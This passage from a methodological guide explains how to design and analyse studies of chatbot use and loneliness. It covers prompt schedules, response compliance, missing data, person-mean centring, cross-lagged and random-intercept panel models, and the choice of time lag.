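| Going without | Did you want to use a chatbot today but go without? How much did that bother you? | Last prompt of the day |
| Dependence | A full scale on loss of control | Before and after the 28 days |

The two momentary questions about chatbots are suggestions that nobody has validated. A strong urge to use a chatbot may only mean that someone needs a recipe, so it is better evidence of dependence when the person is also distressed at going without the chatbot. However, few people will have to go without it on an ordinary day.

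Asking people about their urge to open the chatbot could also create that urge, so the question in the table appears at only half of the prompts, chosen at random. Researchers can then use the logs to check whether people open the chatbot more often in the hour after a prompt with the question than after one without it.

### When to send the prompts

A fixed schedule sends prompts at the same times every day. The study of lonely immigrants in Finland, *Identifying daily-living features related to loneliness*, sent its first prompt at 8 in the morning, its second at 2 in the afternoon and three more between 5 and 10 in the evening. People can plan around fixed times, but they can also prepare for them, and researchers learn little about the hours in between. Someone who talks to a chatbot at 11 every night would not give another rating until 8 the next morning.

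A random schedule usually divides the waking day into equal blocks and picks an unpredictable moment in each. Choi and colleagues' 43 studies drew on 15 datasets. Six of these used roughly this kind of schedule, and only one used fixed times. In four others, participants answered once a day, at a time they chose before going to bed. Asking once a day is the least disruptive method, but people must remember the whole day, and one evening rating can't show whether loneliness came before or after a conversation. An end-of-day questionnaire is better for questions that only make sense then, such as whether the person went without the chatbot that day. *The Association Between Loneliness and Inflammation* combined the two methods, with four roughly random prompts and a final questionnaire that participants opened themselves.

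Few random prompts will arrive soon after a conversation. If someone has one conversation a day and receives five prompts at random times within 14 waking hours, a prompt will arrive in the hour after the conversation on about one day in three, or ten times in four weeks. Researchers could collect more ratings soon after conversations by having each conversation trigger a prompt.

But a study that used only such prompts would have nothing to compare the answers with. *Beyond Her* (Deng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) asked 102 people to talk every day for a week to a companion chatbot built for the study. Participants rated their mood at the first login of the day, after five minutes of conversation and after another five. Mood tended to improve over the three ratings, clearly so in three of the four groups into which the researchers had sorted participants. Since nobody rated their mood when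 they weren't using the chatbot, the study cannot show whether another activity, such as reading for ten minutes, would have improved it as much. People who logged in because they felt low might also have felt better ten minutes later whatever they did.

Deng and colleagues also measured depression before the week of use, at the end of it and a week later. They report that in one group, symptoms rose again after use stopped, and conclude that short-term relief can mask later deterioration. That group had only ten people, and there was no comparison group that kept using the chatbot. The published test result is also inconsistent, because a Z value of 1.05 corresponds to a *p* value of about 0.29, not the 0.040 printed beside it.

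Triggered prompts can still be useful alongside random ones. *Patterns of compliance with ecological momentary assessment for physical behavior in adults* describes a European project in which 626 adults received seven random prompts a day, plus extra ones when an activity tracker detected 20 minutes of sitting or five minutes of walking. A chatbot study could similarly send extra prompts after conversations, but it would have to analyse those ratings separately, because pooling them with the random ones would give too much weight to the moments after a chat. The app would also have to monitor chatbot use in real time, which would make participants more aware of being observed. The example study therefore uses only random prompts, one in each fifth of the waking day.

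The app should send questionnaires whether or not the phone is in use. In Reiter and Schoedel's *Never miss a beep* (2023), a German study of missed prompts, participants received a questionnaire only when they were using their phones. In a chatbot study, that rule would produce too many ratings close to chatbot use and too few from times when people aren't using their phones, such as an evening out.

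### How many prompts people answer

The usual benchmark for compliance comes from Wrzus and Neubauer's (2022) meta-analysis, *Ecological momentary assessment*. According to a later review, *Study Features and Response Compliance in Ecological Momentary Assessment Research*, it pooled 477 articles with 677,536 participants. A typical study sent six prompts a day for a week, and participants answered 79% of them.

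Individual studies can differ widely from this average. *Compliance With Ecological Momentary Assessment Among Patients With Cancer* pooled 23 studies and found almost the same average, 78.6%, but estimated that compliance in a new study could range from 49% to 93%. The Finnish study had the same number of prompts and days as the example study. Its 39 participants could have supplied 5,460 ratings, but the final dataset contained 2,158 observations, or 40%. Missing data from the participants' watches and rings may account for some of the loss.

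Experiments suggest that compliance may depend more on the length of each questionnaire than on the number of prompts. Eisele and colleagues assigned 152 students to answer 30 or 60 questions at a time, three, six or nine times a day. Compliance was lower with the longer questionnaire but did not depend on the number of prompts. *The effects of assessment intensity on participant burden, compliance, within-person variance* reported two experiments with larger groups of students and found no effect of either on compliance, even when one group answered 82 questions at a time and the other 33. In an earlier trial with chronic pain patients, those who received more prompts found the study more burdensome but answered just as large a share of them.

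*Investigating Best Practices for Ecological Momentary Assessment* (Businelle, Hébert and colleagues, 2024) reports the experiment closest to the example study. The experiment followed 411 American adults for 28 days and randomly varied the number of questions, the number of prompts, the schedule and the method of payment.

| Design choice | Compliance |
|---|---|
| 15 or 25 questions | 84.5% or 82.4% |
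| Two or four prompts a day | 82.4% or 84.5% |
| Random or fixed times | 83.0% or 83.9% |
| $1 per questionnaire, or payment by the percentage completed | 83.9% or 83.0% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The experiment was designed to detect differences of 10 to 12 percentage points, so it could have missed smaller ones. Overall compliance was 83.8%, but this excludes 69 people whose phones failed to deliver ten or more prompts and five who answered none.

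Payment does seem to help. Wrzus and Neubauer found higher compliance in studies that paid, and *Predictors of response compliance in ESM / EMA research*, by the survey-app maker m-Path, cites another meta-analysis in which compliance averaged 7% higher with payment. Paying $1 per answer would cost the example study up to $42,000. Compliance was no higher with Businelle and colleagues' other method, which paid nothing to people who answered less than half of their prompts, and more participants found the app annoying.

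Evidence is mixed on whether compliance falls as the weeks go on. *Compliance in Ambulatory Assessment Studies* (2021) compared 488 studies and found lower compliance in studies with more days and more prompts in total, but longer studies may also differ from shorter ones in other ways. In Businelle and colleagues' experiment, compliance was only about one percentage point lower in the second two weeks than in the first, a difference that could be due to chance.

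### When people miss the lonely moments

A compliance rate of 79% is reassuring only if the missed moments resemble the answered ones. Suppose Ana receives 100 prompts. She is lonely at 20 of them and would rate her loneliness at 70, while at the other 80 she would rate it at 30. She answers half of the prompts when she is lonely and 85% of the rest. She had recently talked to a chatbot at 15 of the lonely prompts and 25 of the others.

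| | All 100 occasions | Answered prompts, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 100 | 78 |
| Mean loneliness | 38 | 35.1 |
| Lonely after a chat | 15 of 40 (37.5%) | 7.5 of 28.75 (26%) |
| Lonely with no chat | 5 of 60 (8%) | 2.5 of 49.25 (5%) |
| Gap | 29 percentage points | 21 percentage points |

Her compliance of 78% is almost exactly the average in published studies, but the link between chatting and loneliness has shrunk by more than a quarter.

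Nobody knows how large this problem is, because measuring it would require the missing ratings. Businelle and colleagues found that people with probable depression answered 82.2% of prompts and others 84.3%. That small difference is between people, and the same person could still answer at a different rate on bad evenings than on good ones. The error could also run the other way, if people ignore their phones while enjoying themselves with friends. Reiter and Schoedel's participants were more likely to answer at home and less likely on a train. Adolescents in *In the moment, out of reach?* commonly said they had missed prompts because of sleep in the early morning, school later in the morning and work in the evening.

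Excluding people who answer few prompts raises the compliance rate in the published data, but may remove the people who withdraw when they feel bad. *Within‐person associations between psychological and contextual factors and lapse incidence in smokers* reviewed 61 studies, and about half of them set a minimum level of compliance for including participants in the analysis.

### What the log can repair

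In a study that uses only questionnaires, a missed prompt leaves no record of how the person felt or whether they had used the chatbot. Chat logs still record the use. With them, researchers could see that Ana answered 72% of prompts after a chat and 82% of the others, which suggests that she doesn't miss prompts at random. Whether researchers can correct the result depends on why she missed them. Statisticians distinguish three cases, which Reiter and Schoedel describe for this kind of study.

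Ratings are *missing completely at random* if the gaps are unrelated to the person or the situation, as when an app crashes unpredictably. The study then has less data, but the remaining ratings are still representative. In the Finnish study, a statistical test ruled out that the ratings were missing completely at random.

Ratings are, confusingly, called *missing at random* if whether they are missing depends only on things the researchers have recorded. Suppose that, however lonely she is, Ana answers 50% of prompts after a chat, because she is absorbed in it, and 85% of other prompts. Her observed mean would be 36.6 instead of 38. The log shows which prompts followed a chat, so researchers can weight the answers after chats up to their true share of 40%, which brings the mean back to 38. The missing answers do not distort the 29-point gap in lonely occasions, even without weighting.

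Ratings are *missing not at random* if the chance that a rating is missing depends on the unrecorded feeling itself, as in the table above. The same correction then moves Ana's mean only from 35.1 to 35.4 and leaves the gap at 21 points, because knowing that she had talked to a chatbot does not reveal whether she was lonely at the time.

The standard methods assume that ratings are missing at random. One of them, multiple imputation, fills each gap several times with plausible values predicted from the recorded data, then combines the results. It works better when the data include whatever affects which ratings are missing, so the example study should include the previous rating, the time of day, the day of the study and the person's chatbot use. Location would help too, if participants agree to share it.

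Even a lot of recorded information may not be enough to predict which prompts people will miss. Reiter and Schoedel tried to predict which of 26,750 prompts 592 people would answer, using 402 variables from questionnaires and phone sensors. Given one answered and one missed prompt, their best model identified the answered one 72% of the time. Most of this success came from data on how often and how quickly the person had answered before. Without those data, the figure fell to 59%. The misses that the model couldn't predict could be mostly chance, or they could depend on feelings that no sensor recorded.

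Researchers can test how much this matters by assuming that people were lonelier at the missed prompts than the standard methods predict. They might add 5, 10 or 20 points to every filled-in rating and see whether the conclusion changes. Ana's missing ratings would have averaged 48, about 13 points above those she gave. Adding 13 points to each filled-in rating brings her overall mean back to about 38. The difference in mean loneliness between occasions with and without a chat rises from 8.4 points to 9.7, still short of the true 11.7, because the prompts she missed when lonely came mostly after chats. Researchers could also ask people each morning how they had felt at the prompts they missed the day before. The answers would rely on memory but would give some idea of how many points to add.

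### How repeated questions change the answers

Even when people answer every prompt, their later answers may not mean the same as their earlier ones. In *Intensive, Repeated Self-Report Measures*, Stone, Schneider and colleagues (2026) examined data from 706 American adults who answered prompts for a week. Participants' completion times fell by 32%, mostly over the first nine prompts. Much of this speedup may be harmless practice, but in another study the share of implausibly fast answers rose from 3% to 8% over 49 questionnaires. Paying for each answer may improve compliance, but it also rewards people for tapping through without reading.

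Researchers can use chat logs to check whether participants are answering carefully, a check that most studies of feelings lack. The questionnaire could sometimes ask which apps the person has used since the last prompt, with chatbots as one item in the list. If the answers match the log well in the first week but badly in the fourth, people have probably stopped answering carefully, which would make their loneliness ratings less reliable too.

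People also tend to report more negative feelings early in a study than later, for no apparent reason. Stone and colleagues call this "initial elevation" and describe small to medium effects in four studies, though not all research has found it. It could make everyone in the example study appear to become less lonely. If their chatbot use also fell during the first week, perhaps because a holiday ended, chatbot use and loneliness would appear to be linked. Researchers can reduce this risk by adjusting for the day of the study and discarding the first few days. In the study of loneliness and inflammation, participants practiced for two days before their ratings counted.

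Answering questions about feelings several times a day may also change those feelings. In Businelle and colleagues' experiment, 85% of participants said that answering questions had made them more aware of their thoughts, feelings and behaviour. Someone who reports being lonely five times a day might decide to phone a friend, or to open the chatbot. To test this, the example study could randomly assign some participants to one prompt a day instead of five. The logs record chatbot use equally well in both groups, so a difference in use would show that the extra prompts had changed behaviour. A questionnaire at the end would show whether the prompts had also changed how lonely participants felt.

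### Answers written by AI

People who use chatbots a lot could have one fill in the questionnaire for them. Sehgal and colleagues checked for this in paid online research by comparing the times of 408 workers' ChatGPT messages with the times of 712,930 survey submissions. ChatGPT had helped with 1.00% of the submissions (95% confidence interval 0.72% to 1.32%), and the rate did not rise over more than three years.

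Of the submissions that ChatGPT had helped with, 55% involved a subjective or personal answer, such as an attitude or preference, and 53% involved a choice, a rating or another short fixed answer. Researchers paid for 99.6% of these submissions, including all 60 that had a payment decision on record and instructions that clearly forbade AI.

The average again understates the main risk, because 21 workers, or 5%, accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. Workers who used ChatGPT more each day were also more likely to use it on surveys. If the same pattern held in the example study, about 330 of its roughly 33,000 answers would involve AI, and 15 people would give about 210 of those. That is about 14 answers each, or one in eight of their ratings. These 15 people would probably be heavy chatbot users, whose ratings matter most to the study.

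The true rate may well be lower, because moving a slider takes less time than asking a chatbot where to put it. Consistent with this, Sehgal and colleagues found help more often in longer tasks. Researchers can also search donated logs for the questionnaire's wording in messages sent around each prompt, and remove the matching ratings. This search would miss answers written by another company's chatbot, so researchers should tell participants plainly that they want the person's own rating, even a rough one, and that a missed prompt is better than an invented answer.

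## Comparing each person with themselves

Once researchers have matched each loneliness rating to the chatbot use before it, the example study has up to 140 pairs of numbers for each person. They can then check whether people are lonelier than usual when they have chatted more than usual, using one model for all 300 participants:

*L*ᵢₜ = *a* + *w* × (*U*ᵢₜ − *Ū*ᵢ) + *b* × *Ū*ᵢ + *p*ᵢ + *e*ᵢₜ

*L*ᵢₜ is the loneliness rating that person *i* gives at prompt *t*, and *U*ᵢₜ is the number of minutes of personal conversation with the chatbot since the previous prompt. *Ū*ᵢ is the person's average number of minutes, so *U*ᵢₜ − *Ū*ᵢ is how far their use was above or below their average. The within-person slope, *w*, is the difference in a person's loneliness associated with one more minute of use than their average. The between-person slope, *b*, is the average difference in loneliness between people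 whose average use differs by one minute. The constant *a* is the same for everyone, *p*ᵢ is how much lonelier person *i* usually is than others with the same average use, and *e*ᵢₜ is everything else that affected that rating.

Statisticians call this split person-mean centring. *What happens at night?*, a study of how moods carry over from one prompt to the next, centred its momentary ratings this way. In *The bidirectional relationship between depression and perceived social support among college freshmen*, the slope linking depression to feeling supported was −0.357 when students were compared with each other, but only −0.076 when each student was compared with themselves.

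The gap between *b* and *w* can reflect more than the selection effect, because *b* also includes any effect chatbot use had on people's usual loneliness before the study began. A large *b* with a *w* near zero could mean that lonely people choose chatbots, or that chatbots made them lonely too slowly to detect in four weeks of ratings.

### Why stable differences cancel out

Suppose that loneliness depends on recent chatbot use, on everything stable about the person (*s*ᵢ) and on passing influences:

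*L*ᵢₜ = *w* × *U*ᵢₜ + *s*ᵢ + *e*ᵢₜ

The stable part can include personality, income, a difficult childhood and habitual loneliness, whether or not anyone has measured them. Averaging the equation over all of one person's prompts gives

*L̄*ᵢ = *w* × *Ū*ᵢ + *s*ᵢ + *ē*ᵢ

The stable part is unchanged, because the average of a constant is the constant. Subtracting the second equation from the first removes it:

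*L*ᵢₜ − *L̄*ᵢ = *w* × (*U*ᵢₜ − *Ū*ᵢ) + (*e*ᵢₜ − *ē*ᵢ)

In the two-person example, *s* is 22 for Ana and 62 for Ben, but neither number affects the slope. Economists usually get the same result with a fixed-effects model, which gives each participant a separate constant. Rohrer and Murayama note that the two methods are conceptually equivalent.

Researchers should calculate *Ū*ᵢ from the prompts that the person answered. If they also include chat-log data for missed prompts, the person's deviations no longer average zero, and *w* again reflects some of the difference between people.

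People whose use never changes contribute nothing to *w*. If 90 of the 300 participants had no personal conversations in the four weeks, the within-person slope would describe only the other 210. Researchers would also learn little from it about someone who talks to a chatbot for exactly an hour every night, although that person may be more dependent on the chatbot than anyone else in the study.

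Stable characteristics cancel out only if their effect stays constant, and it may vary even within a day. Suppose living alone adds 2 points to loneliness at midday but 12 points in the evening. A participant who lives alone and chats mostly in the evening will be lonelier at times of heavier use, even if the chatbot has no effect. Adjusting for the sample's average time-of-day pattern would not fully correct this, because people who live with others have a different pattern. Researchers could instead compare each person's evenings only with their other evenings.

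Slow trends cause a similar problem. Someone who has just moved to a new city may become less lonely over the four weeks and also have fewer questions for a chatbot. Adjusting for the day of the study would remove only the trend that everyone shares. Rohrer and Murayama point to a modified model that allows people to change at different rates.

### What changes from day to day

The term *e*ᵢₜ remains after the subtraction. If it contains anything that also affects chatbot use, *w* will be too high or too low.

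| What happens | Chatbot use | Loneliness | How the chatbot appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| An argument with a partner | Rises | Rises | Harmful |
| A free evening, spent partly with friends | Rises | Falls | Helpful |
| A bad day that ends with going to bed early | Falls | Rises | Helpful |
| A lonely hour that prompts a conversation | Rises | Was already high | Harmful |

These errors can be large. Suppose someone normally chats for 10 minutes in the evening and rates their loneliness at 40. On some evenings they argue with their partner, then chat for 30 minutes and rate it at 60. The model would estimate that every 10 extra minutes with the chatbot make this person 10 points lonelier, even if the argument caused the whole difference.

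Researchers would remove the false effect if they compared evenings with an argument only with other evenings with an argument, so the example study should ask whether anything upsetting happened. But they have to think of such events in advance, and they can't ask about everything five times a day.

The confounder in the last row of the table is harder to deal with because it is the outcome itself. The basic fixed-effects model assumes that earlier loneliness does not affect later use, and that neither earlier use nor earlier loneliness affects later loneliness. All three effects probably occur in daily life, so a study with many closely spaced prompts needs a model that includes the earlier rating.

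### The cross-lagged panel model

Most long-term evidence on chatbots comes from panels, in which researchers survey the same people a few times, months apart. Each survey is a wave. For many years, psychologists usually analysed such data with a cross-lagged panel model, which predicts each variable at one wave from both variables at the wave before:

loneliness₂ = *c* × loneliness₁ + *d* × use₁ + error

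use₂ = *f* × use₁ + *g* × loneliness₁ + error

The coefficients *c* and *f* show how stable each variable is. The "cross-lagged" coefficients are *d*, which relates use to later loneliness, and *g*, which relates loneliness to later use. Researchers often read a positive *d* as a sign that chatbots make people lonelier and a positive *g* as a sign that lonely people turn to chatbots.

Hamaker, Kuiper and Grasman showed in *A critique of the cross-lagged panel model* (2015) that this reading can be badly wrong when people differ in lasting ways. Adjusting for one earlier loneliness score does not fully account for how lonely a person usually is, so the model can show an effect that does not exist, reverse the sign of a real one or make the wrong variable appear to have the stronger influence.

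An invented panel shows how this happens. Suppose that chatbot use and loneliness never affect each other. Half of the variation in each comes from stable differences between people and half from random ups and downs at each wave. The stable parts have a correlation of 0.6, perhaps because people who live alone tend to be lonelier and to use chatbots more. The correlation between loneliness at the two waves is then 0.5, and the correlation between use and loneliness is 0.3, both within a wave and across waves. With standardised scores, the model gives

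*d* = (0.30 − 0.50 × 0.30) / (1 − 0.30²) = 0.16

By symmetry, *g* is also 0.16. The researchers would report that loneliness and chatbot use each lead to the other, and with a few hundred participants both results would probably be statistically significant.

The false effect arises when a heavy user and a light user start with the same loneliness score, say 50 at the first wave. Because heavy users in this panel are usually lonelier, the heavy user is more likely to be a habitually lonely person having an ordinary day. The light user is more likely to be a less lonely person having a bad day, and will probably score lower next time. The heavy user therefore seems to have become lonelier by comparison.

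### Separating stable levels from changes

Hamaker and colleagues proposed an alternative, now known as the random-intercept cross-lagged panel model. It divides each score into three parts:

loneliness at one wave = average of everyone at that wave + the person's stable difference from the average + deviation at that wave

The model treats chatbot use the same way and estimates the cross-lagged coefficients only from the deviations. The coefficients now show whether someone who used chatbots more than usual at one wave was lonelier than usual at the next. As *Changes in Size and Interpretation of Parameter Estimates in Within-Person Models* explains, this amounts to person-mean centring, so it adjusts for stable characteristics, even unmeasured ones, provided their influence is constant. In the invented panel, both coefficients would be about zero.

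The model needs at least three waves of data. With two waves of two variables, it has 13 unknown quantities to estimate from only ten variances and covariances. With three waves, it has 20 unknowns to estimate from 21 variances and covariances. Because this margin is so small, the estimates can be unstable, and *Problematic smartphone use and academic procrastination over an academic year* mentions warnings about small samples with fewer than four waves.

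Effects often disappear when researchers switch to this model. *Beyond access* studied older adults in China and found that those with persistently narrow technology use also had persistently more depressive symptoms (the stable parts of the two measures had a correlation of 0.56). But a change in how varied a person's use was did not predict a later change in that person's symptoms (coefficient −0.01, 95% confidence interval −0.11 to 0.10).

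Some researchers still defend the older model. Orth, Clark and colleagues (2021) compared seven models on several datasets in *Testing Prospective Effects in Longitudinal Research*. The random-intercept model fitted the data better, but the older model gave more consistent cross-lagged effects. Orth and colleagues recommend the older model for questions about differences between people and the random-intercept model for questions about changes within a person. In *The Within-Between Dispute in Cross-Lagged Panel Research and How to Move Forward*, Hamaker (2023) reports the related argument that many psychological theories are about lasting differences between people, which the random-intercept model sets aside.

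This defence is partly right. If years of chatbot use have made someone habitually lonelier, that harm is part of their stable level, and a model of deviations will miss it. The older model is also reasonable for prediction. A university that wants to know which students are likely to use chatbots heavily next year doesn't need to know why. But consistent results are weak evidence for a causal claim, because the same stable differences between people would produce the same false effect in one sample after another.

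Lucas (2023), in *Why the Cross-Lagged Panel Model Is Almost Never the Right Choice*, rejects these defences because the older model does not account for stable traits. A reply, *Against the ubiquity of the random intercept cross-lagged panel model*, argues that researchers can often deal with confounders by measuring and adjusting for them. This is true in principle, and the random-intercept model has its own assumptions, such as that stable traits have a constant influence. But in studies of chatbots and loneliness, researchers would need good measures of personality, living arrangements, past depression and much else, which few panels have. Without those measures, the older model is poorly suited to separating the effects of chatbot use from differences between the people who choose to use chatbots and those who don't.

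*Questionable prospective effect of perfectionism on depression* points out that neither model deals with confounders that change between waves. For example, losing a job can leave someone lonely and with time to chat, which can bias the estimates from both models. According to Rohrer and Murayama, effects that happen within a wave also distort the cross-lagged coefficients. Chatbots could easily affect loneliness within hours rather than months.

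### What the chatbot panels can support

*Living with AI Companions* has only two survey waves, so it cannot use the random-intercept model. The researchers surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, and 439 of them again an average of 12 months later. People who used the chatbots intensively at the first survey tended to do so at the second, and those who used them intensively at the second survey reported lower well-being at that time, even after adjustment for their earlier well-being. The path from early use through later use to later well-being had a standardised coefficient of −0.03. Early use had no clear link with later well-being beyond this path.

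The second half of that path relates chatbot use to well-being measured in the same survey, so it can't show which came first. Someone who had a bad year may have turned to chatbots because of it. Adjusting for a single earlier well-being score also leaves some of the stable differences between people in place, as it did in the invented panel.

The researchers attribute the links mainly to people spending less time with others in person. More intensive users reported less time with others (−0.17), and people who spent less time with others reported lower well-being. But the survey asked about time with others only at follow-up, and an unhappy person may see fewer people and chat more, with neither causing the other. The estimates also don't support "mainly". For intensity of use, the path through time with others was −0.02, weaker than the remaining direct association of −0.06, although the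 direct association was not statistically significant.

The study lost 63% of its participants, mostly because they were no longer active on Prolific. Happier people and more intensive users were less likely to return. The researchers used a Heckman correction, this time with a promising variable, the number of approved tasks each person had on Prolific. People with more approved tasks were much more likely to return, and this number may have little to do with well-being. The two could still be related if people who do many online tasks also spend more time alone.

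Among the 331 people in the panel still using chatbots at follow-up, the number who described the relationship in terms of companionship rose from 173 to 217. People's reasons for chatting can change within a year, so if a study divides people into companionship users and others in its first survey, those labels may no longer fit by the last.

A third wave makes the random-intercept model possible but does not guarantee that it works. Hu (2026), in *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students*, surveyed students in China three times in one semester, about eight weeks apart, and had complete data for 1,200. The surveys measured how supported students felt by chatbots rather than how much they used them. Students who felt more supported at the second survey were less lonely at the third, with a coefficient of −0.17, but the same association between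 the first and second surveys was close to zero. Feeling supported also predicted more social anxiety at the next survey, by about 0.16 each time, and more anxious students were later lonelier.

Hu tried the random-intercept model, but it did not converge (the software could not find a stable solution), so the results come from the older model. That model fitted poorly until Hu added direct paths from each measure at the first survey to the same measure at the third. Researchers often need these extra paths when people have stable levels that the model leaves out, so the poor fit suggests that the older model may have missed stable differences between students. The coefficients for social anxiety are the same size as the false ones in the invented panel. They could mean that chatbots make students anxious, or that anxious students find chatbots more comforting than other students do.

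There are other reasons to treat the results with caution. The link between support from chatbots and lower loneliness nearly doubled, from −0.09 to −0.17, in the version with the most control variables. Support from family and friends at the start had a coefficient of −0.05 for loneliness after eight weeks and −0.45 after sixteen, a jump that is hard to explain. Hu recruited whole classes but had no record of who was in which class. Because classmates tend to resemble each other, the true uncertainty is probably larger than reported. Hu presents the findings as predictive associations, and they can't support causal claims.

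*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, by Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn, reports a year-long study of more than 2,000 adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia. Participants could take four surveys, four months apart, and 979 of the 2,149 completed all four, according to Hedrih (2026) in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*. Each survey asked how often people had used chatbots for social purposes in the past four months and how emotionally isolated they had felt.

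| | Predicted more social chatbot use later? | Did more chatbot use predict it later? |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional isolation (one question) | Yes | Yes |
| Low social connection (a broader measure) | Yes | No clear evidence |

The evidence that lonely people turn to chatbots is therefore more consistent than the evidence that chatbots make them lonelier. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn suggests that chatbot use affects how isolated people feel but is unlikely to change their more stable view of their social lives. This is plausible, but getting a clear result for one measure and an unclear result for the other does not show that the effects differ. Folk and Dunn would need to test the difference directly, and they describe their analyses as exploratory.

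Four waves make it easier to separate out stable differences between people, but confounders that change over time could still affect the results. Folk and Dunn checked for some of the most obvious ones, including moving home, breaking up, starting a relationship and becoming a parent. Break-ups tended to precede lower social connection but not more chatbot use, so they are unlikely to explain the link. A slow illness or a falling-out with friends could still explain it. Chatbot use was also self-reported. Only 26% to 30% of participants used chatbots socially at any one wave, so most people provided little information about what happens when such use rises or falls.

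A Japanese study, *Investigating the relationships of ChatGPT usage for various purposes with well-being* (2025), followed 3,533 adults for six months. Its latent change model estimates each person's starting level and how much they change, then relates changes in one variable to changes in another. In the cross-sectional results, people who more often asked ChatGPT questions or sought its advice were lonelier, and lonelier people had lower well-being. The longitudinal results did not show this pattern.

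The researchers suggest that the effects may be short-term. Stable selection, in which lonely people use ChatGPT more but do not become lonelier as their use changes, would produce the same results. Six months may also have been too short for many people's use or loneliness to change much, which would make a real effect hard to detect. The one clear longitudinal finding was that programming with ChatGPT predicted a fall in well-being, without loneliness playing a part. But the study examined seven kinds of use, so even if none had any effect, there would be a 30% chance that at least one looked significant at the usual 5% level, assuming the tests were independent.

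### Why hours and months can disagree

Dunn's earlier experiments found that people felt good and socially connected immediately after talking to a chatbot, which is consistent with the finding that they were more isolated four months later. Suppose one conversation a day lowers a person's loneliness by 4 points for two hours, but over several months these conversations replace calls to friends and raise the person's usual loneliness by 3 points. Ratings given soon after a conversation would be 4 points lower than the person's other ratings. But the relief covers only two of 14 waking hours, so it lowers the daily average by about 0.6 points. After several months, the person would be about 2.4 points lonelier on average than without the chatbot.

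Person-mean centring would hide the slow harm in this example. By the time of the study, the 3 extra points are part of the person's usual loneliness, so subtracting their average removes those points along with the effects of personality and income. A researcher who looked only at the prompts would conclude that the chatbot helps. Surveys four months apart would show the harm but miss the relief that keeps the person coming back.

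Prompts and panel surveys also have different confounders. An argument at dinner can distort a comparison between two prompts but should matter little over four months. Losing a job can distort a comparison between panel waves, but a person's employment may not change during a 28-day study. If the two methods give different results, researchers should therefore first ask whether the results come from different effects or different errors.

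Researchers could study changes over both hours and months in the same people by spreading the prompts out. The example study could send its prompts in four weeks, at the start and after four, eight and twelve months. Comparisons within each week would show what happens in the hours after a conversation. Each week's average, based on up to 35 ratings, would be a steadier measure of a person's usual loneliness than one survey answer. The chat logs could cover the months in between.

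The drawback is that more participants would drop out. In Folk and Dunn's panel, 46% of the people who answered at least one survey answered all four. At that rate, only about 137 of the 300 participants would complete the year, and those who stayed might not be typical of those who started.

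## Choosing the time lag and modelling which came first

Comparing people with themselves does not show whether the loneliness or the conversation came first. Every message and rating is timestamped, so researchers can place each minute of use before or after a rating. They can also choose the lag, the time between the measured use and the measured feeling. If a questionnaire instead asked "Have you used a chatbot since the last prompt?", the prompt schedule would determine the lag.

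### One equation for each direction

The usual model predicts how lonely someone is now from how lonely they were at the last prompt and how much they have used the chatbot since:

loneliness now = *a* + *c* × loneliness at the last prompt + *d* × minutes of use since then + error

A second equation predicts the use that comes next:

minutes of use before the next prompt = *b* + *f* × minutes of use since the last prompt + *g* × loneliness now + error

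These equations resemble the cross-lagged panel equations, but the readings are hours apart instead of months. Each person also has their own constants *a* and *b*, which account for stable differences between people. The coefficient *c* is the carry-over, the part of an unusually high or low rating that remains at the next prompt.

Suppose *c* is 0.3 and *d* is −0.1, and Ben was 20 points lonelier than usual at 16:00. If he then chats for 10 minutes more than usual, the model predicts that at 19:00 he will be 0.3 × 20 − 0.1 × 10 = 5 points lonelier than usual, compared with 6 without the extra chatting. Some of that one-point reduction carries over to later prompts (0.3 points at the next, 0.09 at the one after), so the reductions add up to about 1.4 points.

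The first equation includes the earlier rating to deal with reverse causation, so that the model compares occasions on which people started out equally lonely. Without it, a conversation that Ben began because he was lonely would appear to have made him lonely. In the second equation, researchers can use the exact times in the log to count only conversations in the first hour after the rating, because a conversation three hours later may have more to do with something that happened in between.

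Researchers can fit both equations together as a dynamic structural equation model, in which each reading can depend on the one before. The model estimates each person's usual level, and can also estimate how strongly their readings carry over to the next and how they respond to chatbot use. When someone has few ratings, it uses data from the rest of the sample to improve these estimates. With enough data, the model can allow for measurement error in the ratings. About a third of the variation in a single loneliness rating may be error, and an ordinary regression would then adjust for only part of the earlier loneliness.

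*The CAST-framework* (2026), a guide to measuring social media use, recommends these models for studying loops, such as poor sleep leading to more passive scrolling, a worse evening and another poor night. Ausaf, Rahman and Ghose (2026), in *Understanding Individual Differences in Adolescents’ Emotional Responses to Social Media*, specify a version that lets mood carry-over and sensitivity to likes and comments differ between teenagers. They have tested it only on synthetic data, so there are no findings from it yet about real teenagers.

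### Why the lag changes the answer

The choice of time lag can change the size of an apparent effect, hide it or reverse it. Suppose someone's loneliness is normally 30. On a random half of days, a lonely spell raises it to 60 from just before noon until 18:00. On a random half of those days, the person opens a chatbot at 12:30, and the conversation lowers their loneliness to 40 for two hours. They never chat on other days. In this example, the chatbot helps for a short time, and only loneliness leads to a conversation.

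| Ratings used | Average after a chat | Average without one | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hour apart (12:00 and 13:00), days rated 60 at noon | 40 | 60 | −20 |
| Four hours apart (12:00 and 16:00), days rated 60 at noon | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Four hours apart (10:00 and 14:00), all days | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Average for the same day | 40.0 | 34.3 | +5.7 |
| Average for the next day | 35.7 | 35.7 | 0 |

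The daily figures are averages over 14 waking hours. Only the one-hour spacing recovers the true effect. By 16:00 the relief has worn off. The result for 10:00 and 14:00 is more troubling, because the analysis misses the relief even though the person still feels it at 14:00. The 10:00 rating is 30 on every day, so adjusting for it does not separate days with a lonely spell from days without one. If the chatbot did nothing, the person would be 20 points lonelier at 14:00 on days with a chat than on other days, and the relief happens to cancel this difference exactly. In the same-day averages, the chatbot looks harmful because the person uses it only on lonely days.

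The spacing of the ratings also affects whether loneliness appears to predict chatbot use. A noon rating of 60 is followed by a conversation half of the time and a noon rating of 30 never is, so loneliness at noon clearly predicts use, but the 10:00 rating does not.

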